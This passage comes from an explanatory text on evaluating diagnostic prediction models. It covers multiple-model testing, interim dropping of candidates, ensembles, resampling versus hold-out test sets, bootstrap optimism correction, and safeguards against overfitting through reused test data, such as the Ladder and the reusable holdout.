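Westphal and Brannath also made the development data unrepresentative by strengthening or weakening the effects of some measurements. Every rule did worse, but the one-standard-error rule still had the highest success rate. It also produced the most accurate final models, except when the development data differed most from the study data. In a smaller simulation with five different learning algorithms, it again had more power than testing the winner alone.

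Westphal and Brannath (2019) had reported similar results in *Improving Model Selection by Employing the Test Data*, a machine-learning conference paper. They trained penalised regressions, decision trees, support vector machines and boosted trees on artificial tasks. Choosing the final model by its test results, with a correction for multiple testing, improved its expected performance and made a successful study more likely.

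### Simulations of sensitivity and specificity

Westphal and colleagues reused the simulations from the conference paper to study sensitivity and specificity together. Each of the 144,000 runs had 200 candidate models, 50 from each of the four algorithms. The developers had 400 or 800 patients and used a quarter of them for validation. The evaluation study had another 400 or 800. Between 15% and 50% of patients had the disease.

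They used 24,000 runs to adjust the details of the Bayesian rule, then fixed it and compared the rules on the other 120,000, which kept the rule's development separate from its evaluation. They tested at most 20 models in studies of 400 patients and 28 in studies of 800, and did not try testing all 200.

The table gives the averages for studies of 400 and 800 patients. Final performance is the smaller of the chosen model's true sensitivity and specificity. The last two columns give the chance of a successful study when the required minimum is 10 or 5 percentage points below the best candidate's performance.

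| Models tested | Average number | Final performance | Success, minimum 10 points below best | Success, minimum 5 points below best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation winner | 1.7 / 1.7 | 75.4% / 75.4% | 38.6% / 50.7% | 8.5% / 18.0% |
| Within one standard error | 13.3 / 15.3 | 78.9% / 79.3% | 57.8% / 77.3% | 10.5% / 28.0% |
| Bayesian rule | 9.8 / 13.6 | 79.4% / 80.0% | 60.9% / 83.2% | 11.1% / 30.1% |
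| Truly best model | 1.3 / 1.3 | 81.9% / 81.9% | 74.3% / 91.6% | 23.6% / 51.4% |

(The winner and the truly best model average more than one because tied models all entered the study. No developer could use the last rule, since it requires knowing the true performances.)

The largest gain in power in the table is 32.5 percentage points, from 50.7% to 83.2%. When the minimum was 10 points below the best candidate, the one-standard-error rule succeeded more often with 400 patients than the single-model rule did with 800. But when the minimum was only 5 points below, testing several models could not make up for having only 400 patients, and no practical rule succeeded much more than a tenth of the time.

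Testing several models produced the extra successes without weakening protection against false claims. When the final model's true performance exactly equalled the minimum, the model passed about 1% of the time under the two rules that tested several models and almost 2% under the single-model rule. These rates are all below the 2.5% target.

In the main text of their 2020 preprint, Westphal and colleagues report overall final performances of 0.788 for the Bayesian rule and 0.782 for the one-standard-error rule. The figures in the preprint's detailed table average 0.797 and 0.791, which is the same gap. The single-model figure of 0.754 comes from that table and is comparable only with the other figures there. In the 2022 journal version, they again conclude that testing several models gives a better final model on average and more power.

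### Why power rises more than accuracy

In the sensitivity and specificity simulations, testing several models improved the final model by only 3.5 to 4.6 percentage points, but raised the chance of success by 19 to 33 points when the minimum was 10 points below the best candidate. The best candidate averaged 81.9%, so the minimum averaged 71.9%. The single-model rule produced a model 3.5 points above this minimum on average. In studies of 800 patients, the Bayesian rule produced one 8.1 points above it, more than twice the margin. A study's success depends on this margin, so a moderately better model can greatly increase power.

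Power can also rise even if the model is no better. In the example with ten equally good models, testing all of them raised the chance of success from 80% to 86%, but the winner was no better than the others. Developers benefit because fewer of their studies fail, and patients may get a useful test sooner, but the test will miss just as many cases.

Part of the 3.5 to 4.6 points may come from how the single-model rule ranked the candidates. It chose the model with the highest balanced accuracy, but the simulation measured final performance as the smaller of sensitivity and specificity. The rule would choose a model with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.94 (balanced accuracy 0.82) over one with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.82 (balanced accuracy 0.81), although the first model's performance would count as 0.70 and the second's as 0.80. Developers could avoid this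 mistake, and still test only one model, by ranking the candidates on the smaller of the two figures. Westphal and colleagues did not include such a rule in their comparison.

The 2020 simulations avoid this problem because they used overall accuracy both to choose and to judge the models. In these simulations, the final model improved only slightly. They also used cross-validation, whereas the later simulations used a single validation set that could contain as few as about 15 diseased patients. Rankings based on so few diseased patients are unreliable, so developers have more to gain by postponing the choice.

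### How strong the evidence is

Most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers. *Model Selection and Evaluation in Supervised Machine Learning* (Westphal, 2019), which proposes testing several promising models, is a doctoral thesis supervised by Brannath and examined by Brannath and Zapf. The conference paper and the work on sensitivity and specificity use the same simulations, so they don't count as two separate confirmations.

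The researchers had good reason to use simulated data, because it let them know each model's true performance. But the gain depends on how much the candidates differ and how often they make the same errors, and real projects may differ from the simulations in both respects. On real data, the heart recordings suggest a large gain, but the two breast-cancer data sets on which the group used the one-standard-error rule show none.

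Testing several models also had an advantage in Rink and Brannath's bootstrap-tilting simulations, but the advantage shrank as samples grew, as expected if it comes from correcting unreliable validation rankings. Paraschakis and colleagues' independent comparison did not cover rules for choosing how many models to test.

Developers can try the approach with *cases*, a free software package by Westphal that includes the Bonferroni, maxT and pairs-bootstrap corrections. Other researchers could also test the selection rules on existing data. The MAQC consortium, for example, scored thousands of models on samples that the models' developers had never seen. If the predictions for individual samples are still available, researchers could check how often each rule would have found a better model than the one that performed best in validation.

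### Dropping candidates partway through a study

In the studies described so far, every model stays in the study until the last patient. Treatment trials often drop candidates earlier. *Multi-arm multi-stage trials can improve the efficiency of finding effective treatments* describes trials in which investigators compare several treatments with one control group, examine the results partway through, and stop testing any treatment that seems unlikely to do better than the control.

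Investigators can do this without raising the risk of a false claim by using a combination test. They calculate one Z from the patients before the interim look and another from those after it, and combine the two by a formula they fixed in advance. For two stages of equal size, this could be

Z = (Z₁ + Z₂) / √2.

The second group consists of new patients, so the first-stage results cannot have inflated Z₂, whatever the investigators decided at the interim look. More exactly, *Adaptive Designs in Fast-Track Registration Processes for Digital Health Applications* (2025) requires that, if the null hypothesis is true, Z₂ be no more likely to exceed any given value than a draw from the standard normal distribution, whatever the value of Z₁.

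The investigators still have to correct for the models they dropped. *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multi Arm, Multiple Endpoint, Two Stage Design* (2025) uses closed testing for this. Suppose a study starts with models A, B and C, and only A continues after the interim analysis. To claim that A is good enough, the investigators must reject four hypotheses: that A is inadequate, that A and B are both inadequate, that A and C are both inadequate, and that all three are inadequate.

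Suppose A did best in the first stage and has a p-value of 0.04 in both stages, so that Z is 1.75 each time. For the hypothesis about all three models, a Bonferroni correction triples the first p-value to 0.12, which lowers Z₁ to 1.17. The second p-value needs no correction because the second stage tested only A. The combined Z is 2.07, which exceeds 1.96. The other hypotheses are easier to reject, so A passes.

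If B and C had stayed in the study, A would still have passed, with a Z over all the patients of 2.48 against a Bonferroni critical value of 2.39, so dropping them made little statistical difference. In a drug trial, dropping a treatment frees patients for the remaining treatments, but several models can analyse the same photograph at almost no extra cost. Dropping candidates is more useful when each test needs its own blood sample or readers. In the earlier example of ten models with three radiologists each, dropping seven models at the interim look would allow 21 of the 30 radiologists to stop.

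Interim analyses in diagnostic studies have mostly served other purposes. Zapf, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive trial designs in diagnostic accuracy research*, point out that investigators often know little when they plan a study and may need to change its design later. Fleming, Mwandigha and Fanshawe (2024), in *Practical and analytical considerations when performing interim analyses in diagnostic test accuracy*, focus on stopping a study early when a single test seems unlikely to be accurate enough.

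*A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* (Bibiza‐Freiwald, Vach and Zapf, 2025) also considers a single test. In this design, investigators recruit ordinary patients from the start. At the interim analysis, they add enough diseased people from other sources, such as old records, to equal the number of healthy participants. They continue only if the estimated sensitivity and specificity both exceed preset limits, and they leave the added people out of the final analysis. In simulations of 7,776 scenarios, with 40,000 runs each, counting the recruited patients in both analyses caused negligible bias.

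That result would not hold if investigators used the interim look to choose among models. Suppose they picked the best of ten equally good models on the first fifth of the patients and then included those patients in the final result. If the models' errors were independent, the final score would be too high by about 0.7 standard errors on average, and the risk of a false claim would rise from 2.5% to about 9%. To avoid this, they would need to use a combination test or leave the first fifth out of the final result.

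### Combining the candidates into one model

Developers who cannot tell their best candidates apart can also combine them into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote, and test only that. The ensemble counts as one candidate, so it needs no correction for multiple testing, and its measured performance on fresh patients is unbiased.

An ensemble gains most when its members make different errors. If three models each classify 80% of patients correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote classifies 89.6% correctly. If the models are right or wrong together on a random three-quarters of patients and err independently on the rest, the correlation between their errors is 0.75 and the vote classifies only 82.4% correctly. Candidates trained on the same records by similar methods are likely to be closer to the second case.

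Averaging can also let weak models affect the final product. If a new camera makes seven of ten models unreliable, an ensemble of all ten may fail too, whereas testing the ten separately could identify the three that still work. Developers can guard against both problems by entering the ensemble as an additional candidate. Going from ten candidates to eleven raises the Bonferroni critical value only from 2.81 to 2.84.

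Westphal and Brannath suggested in 2020 that researchers compare the two approaches for power and final performance, but did not do so themselves. Their smaller simulation included random forests and boosted trees, which are already ensembles of decision trees, but they did not average the leading candidates and test the averaged model against the individual candidates.

Developers have to lock an ensemble like any other model, including each member's weight and the cut-off for the combined score. If they choose the weights on a small validation set, they may favour members that did well there by chance. A hospital that uses the ensemble also has to run every member on every patient, and its doctors cannot trace a result to a few measurements as they could with a single sparse regression.

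## The patients a separate test set uses up, and resampling as an alternative

A study needs test patients who played no part in developing its models, however many models it tests, and every one of those patients has to undergo the reference standard. Developers could have used the same patients to train better models or to choose between them more reliably. Some statisticians therefore advise against setting patients aside during development and recommend resampling instead. Resampling uses every patient for both fitting and assessment, but corrects any score a model gets on the patients it was fitted to.

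### The price of a test

Suppose the minimum sensitivity is p₀ and the model's true sensitivity is p₁. A study of one model then needs about

n = [ (z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

diseased patients, where z₁ is 1.96 for a one-sided risk of 2.5% and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. (The same formula, with a 5% risk and 90% power, gives the 179 infected children in the sore-throat example.) To show that a sensitivity exceeds 0.80 when it is truly 0.90, the study needs

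n = [ (1.96 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.30) / 0.10 ]² ≈ 108.

If 10% of recruits have the disease, finding 108 diseased patients means recruiting about 1,080 people. About half of such studies would find fewer than 108 by chance, and investigators who want to be 95% sure of reaching that number need about 1,250 recruits. The sample size depends even more on how far the true sensitivity exceeds the minimum acceptable sensitivity. If the true sensitivity were 0.85, the study would need 471 diseased patients and about 4,700 recruits. The model's complexity does not affect the number needed, as *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* notes, because the study does not have to estimate how the measurements relate to the disease.

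The developers in the earlier example had 2,000 old records, 200 of them from diseased patients. If they could not recruit new patients, a test of this size would take more than half of their records.

Using the 1,080 patients for selection instead would raise the number of diseased patients in the validation data from 50 to 158. Suppose two candidate models have sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.87 and disagree on 12% of diseased patients. The developers would then pick the worse model about 14% of the time instead of 27%, which would raise the selected model's sensitivity by 0.4 percentage points on average.

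The gain from using the test patients for training instead depends on how much the model has to learn. Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, fitted regressions with five predictors to predict which women in labour would need an emergency caesarean. Models fitted to about 128 women had an average AUC of 0.681 on other women, and a model fitted to all 19,215 reached 0.711, a gain of only 0.03 from 150 times as many patients. A neural network that learns from images would probably gain more, but for a simple model the main drawback of a separate test set is the work of recruiting and diagnosing its patients, rather than the lost accuracy.

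### The criticism of data splitting

Holding out a test set is harder to justify when the data set is small, because it removes patients badly needed for training and is still too small to assess the model. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, calls for an end to random data splitting as a way of assessing prediction models. His extreme example is a model for relapse in leukaemia, which its developers trained on 44 patients and tested on ten. The model perfectly separated the three test patients who relapsed from the seven who did not.

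Steyerberg simulated how often this would happen by chance. He ran 100,000 tests at each of several sample sizes, with 30% of patients having the event the model predicts.

| True AUC | Perfect score with 3 events | 95% range, 3 events | 95% range, 100 events | 95% range, 500 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6% | 0.29–1.00 | 0.64–0.76 | 0.67–0.73 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 0.43–1.00 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.78–0.82 |
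| 0.9 | 35% | 0.62–1.00 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.88–0.92 |

With three events, even a mediocre model has a perfect score one time in 16. Steyerberg calls such a test "merely window-dressing". He thinks splitting very large data sets is wasteful but harmless, since a model with fewer than 100 predictors fitted to more than 100,000 events is hardly overfitted. Researchers with that much data would learn more by studying how performance varies between hospitals.

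Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, make the same case with data on 20,207 patients from the CRASH-2 trial. They repeatedly drew smaller samples, built a model for death within 28 days on 70% of each, and tested it on the rest. A sample of 200 left 60 test patients, about nine of whom died. In samples this small, test AUCs varied widely and averaged well below the 0.815 achieved by a model built on all the patients. Shifting patients from the test set to the training set made the AUCs vary even more. Researchers may also be tempted to repeat a random split if they dislike the result.

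Splitting is still common. In the review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, 54 of 119 studies split their data, 39 of them at random.

Neither Steyerberg nor Collins and colleagues object to evaluation studies. Steyerberg considers them essential if they are large enough, and cites a 70-gene test for breast cancer. In the original report, the test set had 19 women, and those classed as high-risk appeared to have 18 times the risk of the others. The figure was 5.1 in a later study of 295 women and 2.4 in a trial of 6,693.

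### How large is large enough

An old rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the event. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) supported this rule by resampling a large data set in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, and recommended 200 or more where possible.

Current guidance replaces the rule with a calculation for each model. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, work through a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Estimating its AUC reasonably precisely would take 347 patients. But doctors also need to know whether the predicted risks are right, for example, whether about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk deteriorate. Checking this agreement, called calibration, takes 949 patients, of whom 408 deteriorate, about four times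 the old minimum of 100.

For models that give a yes-or-no result, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, suggest a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1. By their formula, a sensitivity of 0.90 then requires 139 diseased patients, or 1,383 recruits at 10% prevalence. The 108 diseased patients above are enough to show that the sensitivity exceeds 0.80, but they leave an interval about 0.11 wide.

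### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation lets every patient serve for both training and assessment, but its best score is too high once developers have used it to choose a model. Nested cross-validation removes this bias by putting the choice itself inside the loop:

1. Divide the patients into groups, say ten, and set one group aside.
2. On the other nine groups, carry out the whole development: select the measurements, cross-validate every candidate, choose the best, refit it and set its cut-off.
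3. Run the resulting model on the group set aside and record its verdicts.
4. Repeat for each group, starting the development again from nothing each time.
5. Pool the verdicts to estimate accuracy. Then carry out the whole development once more on all the patients to produce the model for use.

A small example shows why step 2 has to include the choice. Three rules, A, B and C, each classify 30 patients, divided into three groups of ten. The rules need no fitting, so choosing among them only requires counting correct classifications.

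| Rule | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 6 | 23 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7 | 22 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |

Rule A wins with 23 of 30, or 77%. Choosing A first and then "cross-validating" it would change nothing, because A would get the same 23 patients right. Nested cross-validation makes the choice three times:

| Group set aside | Correct in the other two groups (A, B, C) | Rule chosen | Correct in the group set aside |
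|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14, 15, 14 | B | 7 |
| 2 | 15, 14, 14 | A | 8 |
| 3 | 17, 15, 12 | A | 6 |

The total is now 21 of 30, or 70%. The whole difference comes from group 1, where A did unusually well. Without those ten patients the developers would have chosen B, so A's nine correct verdicts there can't count as independent evidence for the choice. The developers would still use rule A in the end, but 70% is the fairer estimate of what choosing in this way achieves. (With 30 patients, its standard error is about eight percentage points.)

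When the candidates do need fitting, ten-fold cross-validation of 100 candidates takes 1,000 fits. Nested cross-validation with ten outer groups repeats this for each group, so it takes about 10,000 fits.

Resampling can also repeat only the steps that the developers have programmed. If they dropped a measurement after looking at a graph of all the patients, resampling doesn't repeat that decision, which can still inflate the score.

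### Correcting for optimism with the bootstrap

The bootstrap takes a different route. It lets the model be assessed on its own training data, estimates how flattering that assessment is, and subtracts the difference. Collins and colleagues give these steps:

1. Develop the model on all n patients and calculate its score on the same patients.
2. Draw n patients at random with replacement.
3. Repeat the whole development on this resample.
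4. Subtract the new model's score on the original patients from its score on the resample. The difference is the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times, average the optimism, and subtract it from the score in step 1.

If the first score is an AUC of 0.85, and the bootstrap models average 0.87 on their own resamples but 0.81 on the original patients, the optimism is 0.06 and the corrected AUC is 0.79.

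The correction is too small for models that can memorise their training data, because a resample contains about 63% of the original patients. Suppose a model memorises every diagnosis in its training data, and the diagnoses are as random as coin tosses. It scores 100% on its resample. On the original patients, it scores about 82%, because it is right about the 63% it has memorised and half of the other 37%. The estimated optimism is 18 points, so the corrected accuracy is 82%, although the true accuracy is 50%. The method therefore suits regressions with few predictors better than highly flexible models. Nested cross-validation avoids this problem because the patients used to assess each model are absent from its training data.

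Bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation, which Ioannis Tsamardinos and colleagues published in 2018, accounts for the choice among candidates and needs far less computing. Developers cross-validate all the candidates once and keep a table with one row per patient and one column per candidate. Each cell holds the candidate's prediction for that patient, made when the patient was left out of training. Developers then draw rows with replacement, find the candidate that does best on those rows, and score it on the rows that were not drawn. They repeat this many times and use the average score as the estimate.

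No model needs refitting, so 100 candidates still take only 1,000 fits. In the example of the three rules, draws that missed A's successes in group 1 would often lead to B being chosen. Each choice rests on only about 63% of the patients, which tends to make the estimate slightly too low. Paraschakis and colleagues, whose cross-validation methods came out best in their own comparison, built on this method.

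### How the methods compare

Smith and colleagues tested several of these methods on data sets small enough for the choice to matter. They divided the caesarean data into 150 small sets and made another 50 from screening records for Down syndrome. Each of the Down syndrome sets had about 15 affected pregnancies and 66 unaffected ones. They fitted a regression to each set, estimated its AUC by each method, and compared the estimates with the regression's AUC on all the other sets pooled.

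Scoring the models on their own training data gave an average AUC of 0.915 for Down syndrome, against a true average of 0.886. For caesareans it gave 0.741 against 0.681. Splitting each set into two-thirds and one-third produced the largest errors of any correction in both cases. The bootstrap and ten-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times did about equally well, with no significant bias.

A single run of ten-fold cross-validation was much less stable than the bootstrap. When Smith and colleagues ran it 50 times on one Down syndrome data set, dividing the patients differently each time, the AUC ranged from 0.805 to 0.964. The bootstrap's estimates for the same set ranged only from 0.876 to 0.893. Harrell (2017), in *Split-Sample Model Validation*, recommends repeating ten-fold cross-validation about 100 times to make it as good as the bootstrap.

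In further simulations with very few cases per predictor, bootstrap estimates tended to be too high, and repeated cross-validation estimates were usually slightly too low. The study is good evidence against small hold-outs, but because all of these models had three or five predictors chosen in advance, it did not test how well any method corrects for choosing among many candidates.

Developers who only want to choose an algorithm may not need nested cross-validation. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared it with ordinary cross-validation for choosing among 12 algorithms on 115 data sets. The algorithms chosen by ordinary cross-validation were, for practical purposes, about as good, provided they had few settings to tune. This is compatible with Varma and Simon's finding that the winning score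 is biased, because the algorithms' ranking stays the same if tuning inflates all their scores by about the same amount.

### A procedure and a model

The main objection to relying on resampling, as noted for cross-validation, is that it assesses a procedure rather than a particular model. In the example of the three rules, the 70% figure combined the results of rules A and B, although doctors would use only A.

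Two models built by the same procedure can perform very differently when data are scarce. In Smith and colleagues' Down syndrome sets, the true AUCs of the 50 models ranged from 0.817 to 0.903. Even a perfect estimate of the procedure's average AUC, 0.886, would have seriously misled a hospital that received the worst model.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that in one standard case cross-validation does not give a lower score when the developers have been unlucky with their training data. The case is linear regression fitted by least squares, with normally distributed errors of constant variance. The true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the model's fit. For a given set of patient measurements, the coefficients and the residuals are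 statistically independent, so the score carries no information about whether these particular outcomes produced a better or a worse model than usual. Another team's score, from patients with the same measurements but different outcomes, would be just as informative about this model's true error.

The proof does not cover the classifiers most diagnostic developers use, although Bates and colleagues cite other work that found only a weak relationship between cross-validation scores and the accuracy of the particular model. The distinction also fades as the number of patients grows while the number of measurements stays fixed, because all the models the procedure might produce become nearly the same.

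The overlap between training sets also makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 cases and 1,000 measurements, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Their proposed remedy shares the name "nested cross-validation" with the model selection method described above, but it is a different method that estimates the uncertainty of the score.

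A hold-out has no such trouble if the developers keep the model they tested instead of refitting it on all the patients.

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, offer a compromise. They test one model on a hold-out, repeat the split many times to find how well such models do on average, and combine the two figures, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose the model is wrong about 20% of the hold-out patients, with a standard error of six points, while models from the same procedure average 14% and truly vary by about three points. The combined estimate is

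(0.20/0.06² + 0.14/0.03²) / (1/0.06² + 1/0.03²) = 0.152.

In simulations, this was about as accurate as the better of the two separate estimates, or more accurate. But the 95% intervals for the AUC contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time, so they are weak evidence that a model exceeds a minimum AUC.

The procedure's performance is still worth knowing, because developers often update their models. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (*Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, 2026) distinguish the model as a finished product from the "pipeline" that produced it. They built a model to predict death after a heart attack, using data from 1,231 patients, and tested it on 1,717 others. Its AUC was 0.780 (95% interval 0.732–0.828). Allowing for the different models that other development samples might have produced widened the interval to 0.718–0.842.

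A committee deciding whether to recommend a model for years of use might prefer the wider interval, but a doctor using the current version needs the narrower one.

### Other hospitals

Resampling one hospital's records cannot show how a model will perform at another, any more than a random split can.

Internal-external cross-validation is a partial answer for developers with data from several places. They leave out each hospital or region in turn, repeat the development on the others, and test the resulting model on the one left out. They then build the final model on all the data. Collins and colleagues describe its use for the COVID-19 model mentioned above, with 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK. The AUC in the region left out was always between 0.75 and 0.77, which is good evidence that the procedure worked consistently across those regions.

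Unlike permanently holding out one hospital, the method shows how much performance varies and leaves all the patients for the final model. But nobody tests that final model. Each hospital also needs enough diseased patients to give a useful score, and the results are weak evidence of performance in later years or in places unlike any in the data. Riley and colleagues used the same COVID-19 model as their example because it needed testing again after vaccines were introduced.

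### When each approach is defensible

With only a few hundred patients from one hospital, resampling is better than a separate test set. Developers should use all the patients to develop the model, repeat every development step in each round of resampling, and present the result as exploratory. Holding out a test set with ten diseased patients would not be enough to confirm the result.

A single split is reasonable when the data set is very large, or when a model takes too long to train hundreds of times, as many neural networks do. Collins and colleagues accept a single split in such cases if both parts are very large, and also when privacy rules prevent researchers from combining two databases.

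Resampling does not replace an evaluation study when a company wants to claim that a particular model is accurate enough for use on patients. That claim is about a locked model in its intended setting, and resampling old records tests neither. Resampling can, however, reduce the risk of a failed study by showing beforehand whether the procedure is likely to produce a model that meets the minimum. If it suggests a sensitivity of only 0.82 against a minimum of 0.80, the developers can improve the model before recruiting 1,080 patients.

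Once an evaluation study is over, developers can use its patients' data to train the next version of the model, although that version will need new test patients.

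## Using the same test data more than once

Recruiting new patients and giving each one the reference standard is expensive, so developers who improve a model after its evaluation study may want to test the new version on the same patients. The corrections described earlier can limit the risk of a false claim when developers test ten models that were all finalized before the study, but they are not enough when developers build a second model after seeing how the first one scored, because the test patients have then influenced the model. Testing that second model on the same patients is called adaptive reuse.

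Developers can partly fit a model to the test patients by hand, without ever looking at those patients' diagnoses. For example, they might drop a measurement, see the test score rise from 0.84 to 0.85, keep the change and try another, continuing for fifty such steps.

### A vote among random classifiers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple way to get a high score from a model that knows nothing. Applied to a test set of 400 patients, half of them diseased, it works like this:

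1. Create 500 classifiers that give every patient a random verdict.
2. Score each one on the test data.
3. Discard those that are right about 50% of patients or fewer.
4. Let the rest vote, and take the majority verdict as the final model.

The classifiers that survive step 3 correctly diagnose 52% of the test patients on average. Each is right slightly more than half the time by luck, and a vote among about 240 of them adds up these small advantages. The final model correctly diagnoses 74% of the test patients but 50% of new ones.

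| Random classifiers | Best single score | Score of the vote | Vote on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 61% | 50% |
| 500 | 58% | 74% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 59% | 90% | 50% |

The second column shows the ordinary optimism caused by selection, which grows very slowly with the number of candidates, while the vote's score rises much faster. In general, the largest error for k models fixed in advance is roughly proportional to √(log k / n), where n is the number of test patients. With adaptive reuse, it can be proportional to √(k/n).

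The vote would appear to exceed a minimum accuracy of 50% even after a Bonferroni correction for all 501 models, because the correction requires a Z of 3.89 and the vote's Z is about 11. Developers who reported only the final model might think that they had tested one model and needed no correction.

The correction fails because the voting committee was not listed as a candidate before the test. It was chosen using the test results, and because each of the 500 classifiers could have been kept or discarded, there were 2⁵⁰⁰ possible committees. After correcting for that many candidates, even a perfect score on 400 patients would not pass, since a coin-tossing model has a 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰ chance of getting one.

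### The reusable holdout

One remedy is to tell the developers less about the test results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a program that stands between the developers and the test data, which they call the holdout. The developers can use the training data freely, but have to send each model to the program, which does the following:

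1. It calculates the model's score on the training data and on the test data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the training score. It adds a little random noise to the threshold so that the developers cannot work out exactly where it lies.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the test score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
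4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

For example, if a model scores 0.85 on the training data and 0.84 on the test data, the developers receive the answer 0.85. They already knew that figure, so they learn only that the model has not badly overfitted. If a model scores 0.90 and 0.82, they might receive 0.826, which is the test score with some noise added. Adding noise is an idea from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual. Because the answer hardly depends on any one patient, developers have little chance to fit a model to the particular patients in the test data.

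Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on artificial data with random diagnoses, using 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 meaningless measurements. Their simulated analyst kept measurements that correlated with the diagnosis in the same direction in both sets, and combined the best 500 into one classifier. With an ordinary test set, the classifier scored over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. When 20 of the measurements did carry information, the analyst still found a good classifier using the reusable holdout.

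The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance of the truth until the budget runs out. The required number of test patients grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but it also depends on how many models overfit, and the constants are very large. By the formula in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, keeping 100 answers within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability, with a budget of ten, would take about 14 million test patients. They did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment used less noise. A company that also used less noise would have to rely on experimental evidence instead of the proof.

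### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a remedy called the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a required step. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. Suppose the best score so far is 0.85 and the required step is 0.01. A submission that scores 0.856 is reported as 0.85. One that scores 0.863 is reported as 0.86, because the Ladder rounds new scores to the nearest step.

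This defeats the voting trick because most random classifiers produce no new information. Each improvement in the best score makes the next one less likely, so only a handful of the 500 would raise the best score.

The Ladder guarantees the accuracy of only the best score so far. The error in that score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the teams adapt their submissions. By Blum and Hardt's formula, keeping the best score within 10 points of the truth over 100 submissions, with 95% probability, takes about 34,000 test patients. If one team holds several accounts, the data required grow in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). The same would apply to several groups within a company that share what they learn.

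These are worst-case figures, and the method can do well with less. In a simulated attack on 4,000 test labels, the Ladder's reported score stayed close to the truth, while an ordinary leaderboard's became strongly biased. The version tested set its own step size with a paired significance test, which Blum and Hardt call a heuristic because adaptive choices break the test's assumptions. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition on photograph quality. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard, so it did little harm to honest competitors, but there had been hardly any overfitting in that competition for it to prevent.

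### Why large public benchmarks held up

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs whose test images researchers had reused for almost a decade. They collected 10,000 new images by the original procedure and ran the published models on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test images.

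Adaptive reuse probably does not explain the fall in accuracy on the new images. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, which widened the gap between them from 26.4 to 28.2 points. The models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered almost the original accuracies when they used only the easiest ones.

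Testing on new images makes it difficult to separate overfitting from distribution shift. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by using 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, which usually splits each test set at random into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, which stays hidden until the end and decides the winner. Some competitions had more than 30,000 submissions, but the public and private scores nearly always agreed closely. Even among the top tenth of submissions, public scores typically exceeded private scores by less than one percentage point.

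Individual teams can still overestimate how well their models perform. In a physics competition on detecting the Higgs boson, one team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. It had been adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why reusing test data has generally done no harm, and more than one may be right. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect using the Ladder. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues point to the similarity between models. Pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent, so testing another model revealed less about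 the test data than it might have.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) note in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that ImageNet has 1,000 possible labels, so a wrong guess reveals little about the right one. Their best deliberate attack inflated the score by only about three points after 5,000 queries.

### Why small medical test sets may not

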